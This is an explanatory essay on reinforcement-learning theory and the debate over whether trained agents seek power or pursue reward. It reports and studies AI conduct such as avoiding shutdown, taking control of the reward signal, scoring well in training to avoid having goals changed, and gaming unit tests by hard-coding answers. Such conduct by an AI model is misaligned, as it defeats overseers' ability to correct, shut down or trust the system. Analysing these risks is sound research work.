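In the simplest case of a formula from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), an action's logit rises if the action earns more than the current average reward, but the rise is proportional to how often the policy already takes that action.

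From a uniform start, V is 0.633, and the best action's logit rises at 0.122, compared with 0.089 for the first action's. At a learning rate of 1, the best action has more than half of the probability after six steps. If training instead starts with 98% on the first action and 1% on each of the others, V is 0.892. The first action's reward of 0.9 is still slightly above this average, but only because the worthless third action pulls the average down. The first action's logit therefore rises at 0.0078, about seven times as fast as the best action's, which rises at 0.0011, and training moves probability from both rare actions to the common one. For nearly 500 steps the best action becomes less likely, falling from 1% to about 0.55%, while the average reward climbs from 0.892 to 0.899. The best action recovers only once the third has nearly vanished, and it takes about 2,000 steps in all to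 reach half of the probability. The reward curve has an early gain and then a long flat stretch near 0.9, which looks very much like convergence.

Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. They conclude that a wrong reward can therefore train a better policy than the right one. Suppose a faulty grader gives the first action 0 instead of 0.9. From the same 98% start, the best action's logit then rises at 0.0099 while the first action's falls, and the best action's probability passes 50% in fewer than 60 steps. From a uniform start the same error would matter little, since the correct reward takes the best action past 50% in six steps.

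Their analysis classes other errors as benign. An output whose mistaken reward is below the policy's starting average generally doesn't gain probability. A wrong reward also has little effect if the starting policy almost never produces the output. But the starting probability that this second guarantee permits shrinks exponentially with training time. In the bound, two units of training time, with features of length one, divide it by e^20, or about 485 million. An error on a rare output is therefore harmless for a while, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays harmless. A bad output that wrongly earns a middling reward can also impede the policy's improvement, as the 0.9 action does, even if it is never the highest-rewarded option.

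The theory covers one prompt, exact gradients and policies that are linear in fixed features. Shang and colleagues tested whether it carries over to language models. Rewarding partially correct answers could hurt training if the initial model was noticeably more likely to give a partially correct answer than a fully correct one. They also tested reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. A measure of reward model accuracy that accounts for how much each mistake is expected to harm training typically predicted the trained language model's quality better than one that counts all mistakes equally, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

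### Long plateaus and lost coverage

With many states, the delays can compound. In 2021, Li and colleagues constructed an MDP with three actions in which softmax policy gradient, again with exact gradients, needs a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), even though the starting policy is benign and the starting states are spread out. The right action in an early state looks inferior until the policy has learned how to act in later states. Its probability falls in the meantime, so the longer the later states take to learn, the further that probability has to climb back.

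Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that starting from a pretrained model doesn't remove the problem. They measure a base model by its coverage, the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. They construct a case with a single prompt and coverage of at most 6. Drawing 25 answers from that model and keeping the best would find an optimal answer about 99% of the time. Yet REINFORCE, started from the same model, first drives the optimal answer's probability down to an exponentially small value, even though the average reward rises at every step. It then needs exponentially many steps to bring the probability back up. They call this coverage collapse, and the three-action policy above went through a mild version of it.

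Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. A strong penalty preserves coverage but keeps the policy close to the base model and far from optimal. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their example, a penalty weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal also lets the best answer's probability fall almost to zero during training, before the penalty has a noticeable effect. They propose using a strong penalty but periodically replacing the base model with the most recent policy as the reference point. Each stage then makes a small, safe improvement, and these improvements accumulate. For policies that train a softmax layer on top of fixed pretrained features, they prove that the total number of samples and steps depends on the base model's coverage.

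The collapse theorem proves that a bad case exists, but not that such cases are common. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in real training because their example is so simple, but this is a judgement. The theorem does show that, even with a good base model, a rising reward doesn't guarantee that training is approaching the best answer the base model could already give.

### What sampling adds

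The results so far assume exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled actions, so an unlucky run of samples can decide the outcome. The outcome can also depend on the baseline, the number that training subtracts from the reward when computing an update. In plain REINFORCE, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, so textbooks treat it as a way to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues (2021) studied the natural policy gradient, a variant whose steps do not shrink as the policy becomes more certain. They found a problem with three actions in which the baseline that minimises noise leads, with positive probability, to permanent convergence on a suboptimal action, while a baseline that gives noisier updates leads to the optimal action with certainty.

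In the running example, suppose training uses the natural gradient from a uniform start, with a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.5. If the policy draws the first action, the reward of 0.9 exceeds the baseline, so the action becomes more likely and the policy will probably draw it again. While it keeps doing so, the probability of drawing any other action soon falls by about a third with every step. Because these probabilities have a finite sum, there is a nonzero chance, roughly 10%, that the policy draws the first action forever. With a baseline of 0.95, drawing the first action makes it less likely, and only the best action becomes more likely when drawn.

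Language models also get no signal when all their sampled answers earn the same reward, whether they all succeed or all fail, because every r(a) − V is then zero and so is the update. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. A batch of 64 attempts contains no solution 99.4% of the time, and even the exact gradient on the correct answer's logit is only 0.0001. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes if the rewards of the model's answers hardly vary, even if their average is far below the best possible. They found that a short phase of supervised training beforehand, on as few as 1% of the prompts, could be enough for reinforcement learning to make progress. The supervised examples give the model answers it would hardly ever have sampled.

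### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Reaching the optimum is desirable only if the reward measures what the developers want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens between no optimisation and complete optimisation when the reward is a proxy for something else. It defines optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α), where α sets how strongly the policy is pushed towards randomness. At λ = 0 the policy acts at random, and at λ = 1 it is optimal for the proxy. The paper computes the policies between these extremes in two ways. In the first, the policy maximises the proxy reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. In the second, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q*/α), where Q* is the action's value if all later choices are optimal.

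Apply the second version to three actions with proxy rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, as before, but with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0:

| α | Pressure λ | First action | Second action | Third action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 40% | 44% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 41% | 57% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
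| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Low pressure mostly removes the third action, which scores badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Once that action is gone, the policy can raise the proxy further only by moving from the first action to the second, which lowers the true reward. At full pressure, the policy is optimal for the proxy but no better than random choice on the true reward.

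Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. For any reward function, the expected total reward is a linear function of this list, and the possible lists form a shape with flat sides. In the example, the shape is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same one of the three actions. The policy starts in the middle and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also raises the true reward at first, because the directions that raise the two rewards fastest are only about 35 degrees apart. The policy then reaches the side where the third action's probability is zero. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that side towards the proxy's best corner, which lowers the true reward. In larger problems the policy may reach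 many sides, and the true reward could start falling each time the policy changes direction.

They tested how common the effect is in grids, branching trees and randomly generated MDPs. They mixed pairs of random rewards in different proportions, so that some proxies were close to the true reward and others were far from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs with rewards that developers write. The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward can be bounded. In the triangle, the rule stops the policy exactly where it meets the side, at a true reward of 0.74. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments. It is conservative because it guards against every true reward within the angle, and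 on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment.

All these policies came from value iteration, which can optimise the reward as closely as one chooses. A network that stalls at a mediocre action optimises it less than its developers intended. This optimisation error lowers the policy's expected reward, but can still be an advantage to the developers if the reward doesn't capture what they wanted.

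### What theorems about optimal policies imply for trained ones

The best-known attempt to predict the behaviour of advanced agents from optimality alone is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It defines the power of a state as the average value an optimal policy could get from there across many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for the state itself. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives one such number for ever, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, it picks the one with the higher reward, so the power is 2/3.

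Their main results compare options by rearranging rewards. Suppose Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost, and the game can end in three ways: he dies at once, he ends up with a cherry, or he ends up with an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 respectively, dying is optimal. Swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival optimal, so for every assignment that favours death, two favour survival. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options following one action contain a copy of those following another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function. An MDP usually represents shutdown as a state with no way out, so for most rearrangements, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

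"Most" here means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each weighted equally, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is not how people choose rewards. They also give an environment in which the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions, which shows that "optimal policies seek power" is not a tautology. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought this last concession undermined the whole approach. In an exchange with Turner, he argued that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The optimal human, measured by reproductive fitness, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we learn nothing about actual people from this. He argued that an optimal policy for a large environment is a cheat sheet with the right answer to every situation, and that it resembles skill only in very simple cases.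 A randomly initialised network trained on a random reward will probably get stuck early and never represent a goal. Ngo also suggested that gradient descent might be much better at producing agents that follow rules than agents that plan for consequences, in which case agents could do well on almost any reward without acquiring a drive for power.

Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, but he added that the proofs cover tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo answered that such proofs then cover almost none of the interesting agents. Turner's better argument did not depend on convergence. We can predict that Garry Kasparov won't allow a checkmate in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game. Similarly, if an agent can achieve most goals more easily while it is switched on,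 and people can see this, then a more intelligent agent will see it too. Turner also defended idealisation in general, arguing that a physicist who first models a cow as a sphere can add realistic features later.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen had been a serious error which made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as statements about an agent that plans with an internal utility function, not about optimal policies for a training reward. The convergence results support this view, since a policy that starts at 98% on a mediocre action can spend a very long time far from the optimal choice. The Kasparov argument applies only to an agent that looks ahead. The theorems take such an agent and its goals as given, so they don't show whether training would produce them.

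*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it choose from the first set, rearranging the setting makes it choose from the second. If n different rearrangements do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The decisions need not be good, but a procedure that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable, however good that outcome is.

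Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning, never leaves the first room. Changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't change where it ends up, so it isn't retargetable. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword, would stay in the first room only if a key there were worth more. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, should be more retargetable still. Turner and Tadepalli infer that as reinforcement learning improves, trained agents will become easier to redirect and will therefore tend more strongly to keep their options open. They label the step from games to real-world agents as speculation.

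The condition is general enough that a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random also satisfies it, because two of the three endings involve survival. This procedure "tends to seek power" in the technical sense without steering towards anything. The theorem therefore identifies a tendency across settings, and other evidence is needed to conclude that a particular agent would work to stay switched on.

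Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for each state, and that this goal need not be the training reward. The agent's possible goals are all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and they call these the training-compatible goal set. In the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues, the set would include reaching doors and reaching red things. The agent then enters a new state in which it can shut down or carry on.

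Training never visited the states that follow, so rearranging the goal's rewards for them does not affect anything the agent did in training. If shutting down is optimal for a goal, one can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other state's reward repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to carry on, provided the discount factor is high enough. With γ = 0.9, a state that takes ten steps to reach and that the agent can then occupy forever is worth 3.9 discounted visits, more than the one visit to shutdown. With γ = 0.8 it is worth only 0.67, and the swap may fail. If n such states are each worth more than one visit, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which it is not indifferent. That fraction is three quarters for three states and 99% for 99.

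Krakovna and Kramar turn this fraction into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this among the simplifications they would like others to relax, along with non-negative rewards, a finite number of states and a new situation from which no training state can be reached. The uniform choice is the least plausible of these assumptions. Supervised training does not pick uniformly among solutions with the same loss, since the starting weights and the learning rate affect which one it finds, and there is no reason to expect reinforcement learning to do so. A network's goal also would not normally assign an unrelated reward to each unseen state. For example, an agent that values red things values them in new mazes too, so changing the rewards there would also change its goal in the old mazes.

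Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to using such theorems as evidence that AI could permanently disempower humanity. That conclusion requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and the usefulness of power alone doesn't establish that they would. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Turner and colleagues prove theorems only about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they conjecture, without extended argument, that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

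Thorstad makes four other objections. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent reasons against doing so. They assume little or nothing about designers, who do not choose rewards by random permutation. Some of the threats may have easy technical fixes. The theorems' agents also lack moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

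The complaint about simple agents is weaker than it looks against the 2019 theorems, because an optimal policy is a rule from states to actions, and the theorems apply however simple the computation behind it is. The reward functions that Turner and colleagues count also include one that penalises resisting shutdown, although it is outnumbered by versions that assign the same rewards to different states. This makes the complaint about designers more serious, since they may have trained for exactly that function. Krakovna and Kramar partly address this complaint by keeping only goals that fit the training behaviour, but they still rely on counting for everything training left open. Settling the matter would require knowing how likely gradient descent is to produce each of the remaining goals, and none of the theorems provides those probabilities.

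## The argument over whether reward becomes a trained agent's goal

Many goals can fit an agent's behaviour in training, but reward itself seems an especially strong candidate because training scores every action by it. An agent with this goal would do its job only as long as that was the best way to get reward. Since at least 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether to expect such agents, and much of the disagreement is about how reward changes a network.

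### The selection argument

The case for expecting agents to want reward can be set out in four steps:

1. Training changes a policy so that it earns more reward.
2. In any situation, an agent that wants reward and understands how to get it earns at least as much as an agent that wants something else.
3. Training that continues for long enough, on a capable enough network, therefore produces an agent that wants reward.
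4. That agent will still choose reward when reward and the task come apart, for example by taking control of whatever issues the reward.

The first step is roughly right, because the average REINFORCE update points towards higher expected reward, although training can stall far from the best policy. On the second step, a reward-seeking agent only ties with an agent whose different goal calls for the same actions. In the red-door mazes, an agent that wants doors, one that wants red things and one that wants reward all earn the maximum reward. The third step therefore needs a reason why reward-seekers score higher, or why training favours them among agents that score the same.

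Some people skip these steps and treat the conclusion as part of what reinforcement learning means. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known reply to the selection argument, opens with a textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning "to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition describes the training algorithm's target, and Turner complains that readers apply it to the trained policy. Turner says the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did this in a talk at an alignment workshop. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a high-reward policy. Turner replied that the slides were about how trained policies behave outside their training situations, though Bengio had later seemed to back away from the claim.

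### What reward strengthens

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

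The essay begins with how reward changes a learner. In its example, someone goes out for pizza thinking that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby and that a slice this close to their mouth is ready to bite. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes similar thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. None of those thoughts was about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not more interested in reward. If they had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought.

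The second step applies this to a robot. A person presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot's network. Eventually the robot learns what the button does. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and asking why the robot would press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to avoid the button, since it can predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to prevent unwanted changes to its values, which would be a way of seeking power without any interest in the reward.

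The essay originally said that policy gradient methods strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The update makes the action more likely in that situation by changing every parameter that can affect its probability, including those that played no part in the decision.

A robot with two weights shows why the correction matters. It scores each possible action by adding a weight *a* if the action puts rubbish in the bin and a weight *b* if it expects the action to bring reward. Doing nothing scores 0. At the start *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the robot correctly expects reward for binning rubbish, but this expectation doesn't affect what it does. It bins the rubbish with probability 0.73. If it does so and receives a reward of 1, at a learning rate of 1, both weights rise by 0.27. The expectation of reward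 will now influence later choices, although it didn't influence this one. If the robot had not represented reward, the input to *b* would have been 0 and *b* would not have changed. Turner's first step therefore holds for a network that has no representation of reward while it acts, but not for one that represents reward and isn't yet motivated by it.

Training raises both weights by the same amount, so *a* − *b* stays at 1. When the probability of binning the rubbish reaches 99.9%, *a* is 3.95 and *b* is 2.95. If the robot must then choose between binning rubbish with the reward switched off and pressing the button itself, it picks the rubbish 73% of the time, so it is not a reward optimiser. But if it must choose between pressing the button and doing nothing, it presses the button 95% of the time. This resembles what Turner expects of generally intelligent agents, that they will care about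 reward somewhat but care more about other things. A robot that started with the weights reversed, at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, would have had the same record in training but would choose the button over the rubbish 73% of the time.

So the starting network matters, and the essay's argument is weaker for one that has been pretrained. Turner asks why an agent early in training wouldn't already think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it", and answers by asking why, in a blue room, it wouldn't think "if putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall, do it". This is a fair answer for a network with random starting weights, which has no more reason to represent reward than wall colour. But a pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, a case Turner said in the essay was not yet analysed. In a follow-up essay of December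 2025, Turner grants the point and withdraws the argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the system knew about reward. In terms of the two-weight robot, a language model can have an active input to *b* from the first update, and its *b* may not start at zero.

### Everything that goes along with reward

Turner's third step is that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for every condition that is necessary and sufficient for reward in training. Reaching something red is one such condition in the red-door mazes, and Turner expects there to be many others.

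Elsewhere, Turner replied to an argument that selecting agents for human approval should produce agents that maximise approval. He pointed out that agents with the goal "approval until next year" would pass the same selection. Objecting that this goal is more complicated relies on a claim about how networks learn, not just on selection. Turner compared reasoning from selection alone to that of a gunsmith who concludes that wolves will evolve rifles because wolves with rifles would have more offspring, even though no series of mutations leads to rifles.

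Training also can't select directly for how an agent would behave outside training. Turner compared this to hiring a dogsitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, which helps a little if people who steal in front of their employer also steal when alone. But the owner can't select directly for what a dogsitter will do in an empty house.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected in a 2022 critique that as agents train on more kinds of task, fewer proxies should correlate with reward in all of them. Red objects may correlate with reward in one maze, but they have nothing to do with writing sonnets or fixing code. An agent that pursues an imperfect proxy loses reward on the tasks where the proxy fails, so selection should favour agents that represent reward directly. Chan drew partly on work on image classifiers, in which retraining on rebalanced examples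 is often enough to remove a misleading correlation.

The robot shows a version of this effect if it practises several tasks equally, in small steps. It has a separate weight for each task, starting at 1, and one shared weight on expected reward, starting at 0. Practising any task raises the shared weight, while each task's own weight rises only when the robot practises that task. The table shows the weights once the robot does each task 99.9% of the time, and the chance that it would then choose reward without the task over a task without reward.

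| Number of tasks | Weight on each task | Weight on expected reward | Chance of choosing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 2.95 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.94 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.37 | 98% |

With ten tasks, the robot becomes a reward optimiser, even though it did not pursue reward at first. *Reward is not the optimization target* had already described how this could happen. Under broad training, many tasks can together reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforces only its own narrow routines. Turner replies in the same piece that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

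As the table shows, that reply is weak if "doing the rewarded activities" means having ten separate routines. It is much stronger if the network has another general concept, such as doing what the user asked. If the robot has a third weight, *c*, for that concept, *b* and *c* rise together on any task where doing as asked and getting reward coincide, and the difference between them stays the same however many such tasks there are. Wider training removes narrow proxies like redness, but it does not by itself separate reward from other equally general goals.

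Grading mistakes do separate them. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a test suite contains a wrong test, and the answer that passes it earns reward even though nobody asked for that answer. That update raises *b* and leaves *c* unchanged. This is the kind of case the selection argument lacked before, in which the agent that pursues reward scores higher. How far this pushes a real model toward pursuing reward depends on how often its graders are wrong and how often it exploits their mistakes, both of which vary between training runs.

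A commenter on Chan's critique replied that developers don't want their agents to exploit mistakes and will adjust the architecture, the reward and the length of training to prevent it, so they act as a second selection process that works against the first. Chan answered that developers have to judge these adjustments by some measure. If they stop training when a second score looks best, for example, they are selecting for a combination of the two scores. Selection therefore still has a target, though a different one, and an agent has fewer mistakes to exploit if the second measure catches some that the first misses.

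Turner's numerical estimates were less extreme than the essay's title suggests. In the exchange about human approval, Turner gave a 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they value reward for its own sake at least somewhat.

### What evolution selected for

The essay's fourth step is a counterexample. Evolution selected people's ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a gene that its carriers pass on through their own offspring and through the relatives they help. Yet hardly anyone tries to maximise that number. Selecting hard for something therefore does not always produce creatures that pursue it, so the selection argument is invalid as a general rule. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often selection for reward would produce agents that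 pursue reward.

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI safety and psychology, has questioned whether evolution selected for fitness in the first place. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, and 60% of the copies in the population are the pale version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of the 48 mixed moths and half of the 16 with two dark copies. If every breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The fitness of the pale version is 5,400/120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 32.5. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness.

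In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. For example, bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote spread by killing their rivals. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, and a toxin would work again. Sotala argues that people mostly still want what evolution selected their ancestors to want, including children, status and food, and that their lack of a drive for fitness doesn't show that selection failed. Developers usually keep their criterion fixed, so a trained system should be more likely than an evolved organism to do what it was selected for.

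This account changes the reason for Turner's conclusion but not the conclusion itself. The breeder gets pale moths even though no moth cares about its own fitness. A reply to Sotala compared fitness to reward in REINFORCE, which also measures the strength of an update. If reward corresponds to fitness, then binning rubbish corresponds to paleness, and consistent training should produce an agent that bins rubbish. However, the account does weaken evolution as evidence that training will produce goals wildly different from anything it rewarded.

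Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, thought Sotala understated the divergence. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, yet almost every man who could do the same chooses not to, even though he understands that it would spread his genes. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so evolution never selected for using them. Both sides accept that people don't pursue fitness, but they disagree about how much this should worry anyone who wants to predict how an agent will behave in new circumstances. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that broad drives can lead to unprecedented actions. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are old, but they eventually led people to eradicate smallpox. An agent can therefore surprise its developers even if it has kept the goals that training gave it.

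The analogy has another weakness, which matters more for language models. For almost all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so there were no thoughts about fitness for evolution to strengthen. Human ancestors resemble a robot whose *b* has no input. The evolutionary record contains nothing comparable to a language model that already has the concept of reward.

The brain's reward system, which changes people within their lifetimes, is a closer comparison to an agent's reward. Turner argues that if learning always turned reward into the goal, it could force anyone into drug addiction. Value iteration would pass a drug's high value back through every intermediate step, until a person on the other side of the world set off to get it. Real people can decline to try a drug and so never receive the reward that would change them.

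But the essay concedes in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, most people fit the essay's definition of a reward optimiser, at least for pizza. Turner thinks pleasure and the brain's learning signal are probably different but doesn't claim to know how they are related. People are therefore poor evidence for either side until someone establishes what the brain's reward is.

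### Agents that plan for reward

Some systems aim at reward because their designers built them that way. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward but doubts that any real training method approaches it. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which do not build a model of the environment to plan with. These methods include REINFORCE and PPO, which developers have often used to train language models.

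Gwern argues that AlphaZero is a clear exception. Its network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and a tree search uses the estimates to explore possible continuations. If the search runs long enough, every line reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and override any mistake in the estimates. On this view, the network only stores shortcuts for the search. Gwern also points out that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program would play this way if it maximised its chance of winning rather than the number of pieces it captured.

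Turner replied that the search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, so the system may be aiming at whatever those estimates track, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Either view can be right, depending on how far ahead the search looks. Near the end of a game the search reaches actual outcomes, but in the opening it relies almost entirely on the estimates.

The reward that AlphaZero plans for is also narrow. It is the result of a game under the rules, which the program works out inside its own simulation. The search has no model of the computer that records the result, so it cannot weigh winning the game against altering the record, which is the choice that defines a reward optimiser. AlphaZero does show that a system can plan for what its reward function measures.

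Developers can add the same kind of search to a language model by having it write several answers and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system then selects for a high score, whether or not the language model itself has that goal.

Gwern's more far-reaching objection is that model-free training can itself produce a policy that tracks reward. For example, a machine might have two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network, with no inputs, to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling the left one. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the reward switches levers from time to time during its training. With its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times after a switch and then changes over, because it has learned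 to infer from missing rewards where the reward has moved. The update rule is the same in both cases, but only the second network's actions depend on reward after training ends.

The example shows that policy gradients can produce an agent whose behaviour follows reward. However, pulling levers has no purpose apart from the payout, so the example can't show whether the network would choose reward over a task's purpose if the two conflicted. Gwern thinks that language models belong with planners and do optimise reward. Turner thinks the essay's argument applies to them because they are trained with policy gradient methods. The two lever-pulling networks show that knowing the training method isn't enough to settle this, so one would have to examine what a given language model computes when it chooses an action.

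### Agents that score well whatever they want

Another argument accepts that capable agents will pursue reward during training but denies that this shows what their goals are. Suppose an agent understands that it is in training and wants something in the distant future, such as a large number of paperclips. If it scored poorly, training would change it, and the changed agent might not make paperclips, so it collects as much reward as it can. An agent that wanted staples would do the same. If every long-term goal leads to the same actions, changing the goal does not change the score, so the gradient with respect to the goal is zero. Training continues to improve the agent's abilities but does not favour one long-term goal over another.

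If the premise holds, the calculation is right. Training would leave the agent's goal unconstrained, just as the data left one quantity unconstrained in the two-weight model of supervised training. The selection argument would then be correct about behaviour in training but wrong about the goal, since the agent would give up reward to make paperclips as soon as training could no longer change it.

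People who make this argument often conclude that the agent's goals will be random, but that conclusion needs a further step. In the two-weight model, the unconstrained quantity stayed at its initial value. By the same reasoning, an agent could keep the goals it had when the pressure on them stopped, including good ones. Defenders of the argument reply that gradient descent keeps rebuilding the mechanisms that make the agent capable, and that the rebuilt agent may store different goals in different parameters. They point to small networks that first memorise their training examples while a general solution slowly forms in the same parameters and then takes over. This shows that gradient descent can replace one way of solving a problem with another, but the claim that it replaces goals in the same way is a guess.

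The premise also requires the agent to know that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and work out every time it acts that a high score serves its goal. An agent that fails any of these conditions loses reward, and training then does tend to change its motives. The argument describes a possible end point for very capable agents, but it doesn't establish what their goals were before they reached it.

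### Specification gaming and Turner's later position

By 2025, language models often passed tests in ways their developers had not intended, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. Many people took this as evidence against the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Olli Järviniemi had written a favourable review of the essay, then retracted the review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He wrote that it is not true by definition that models care about reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests is a real example.

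In a follow-up essay, Turner answers that the critics conflate two behaviours that researchers call "reward hacking". Specification gaming means scoring well by an unintended route, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking observed in language models is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about. In one experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only a tiny fraction of trials, which Turner counts as evidence for the 2022 essay.

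The follow-up keeps three claims. The first is that reward is not an agent's goal by definition. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, because they serve to change the network, and designers often reward intermediate progress that they do not value for its own sake. The third is that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly optimise the reward signal. None of the objections above refutes the first claim, and the second is largely advice on how to think about rewards. The third is a prediction, and Turner is less confident in it now than in 2022. Models already have a concept of reward, and they are trained on text that describes clever AIs as always chasing it, so they may come to behave that way. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

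Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously, and has stated two conditions under which this would turn out to be wrong. The first requires a credible published result about a system trained by reinforcement learning, with three features:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, the system takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
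- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction is that reinforcement learning alone would not produce such behaviour. It fails if the first prediction fails and any one of three conditions is met: the result recurs in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, it persists after researchers reliably remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI from the model, or a credible analysis traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning and rules out imitation of that stereotype.

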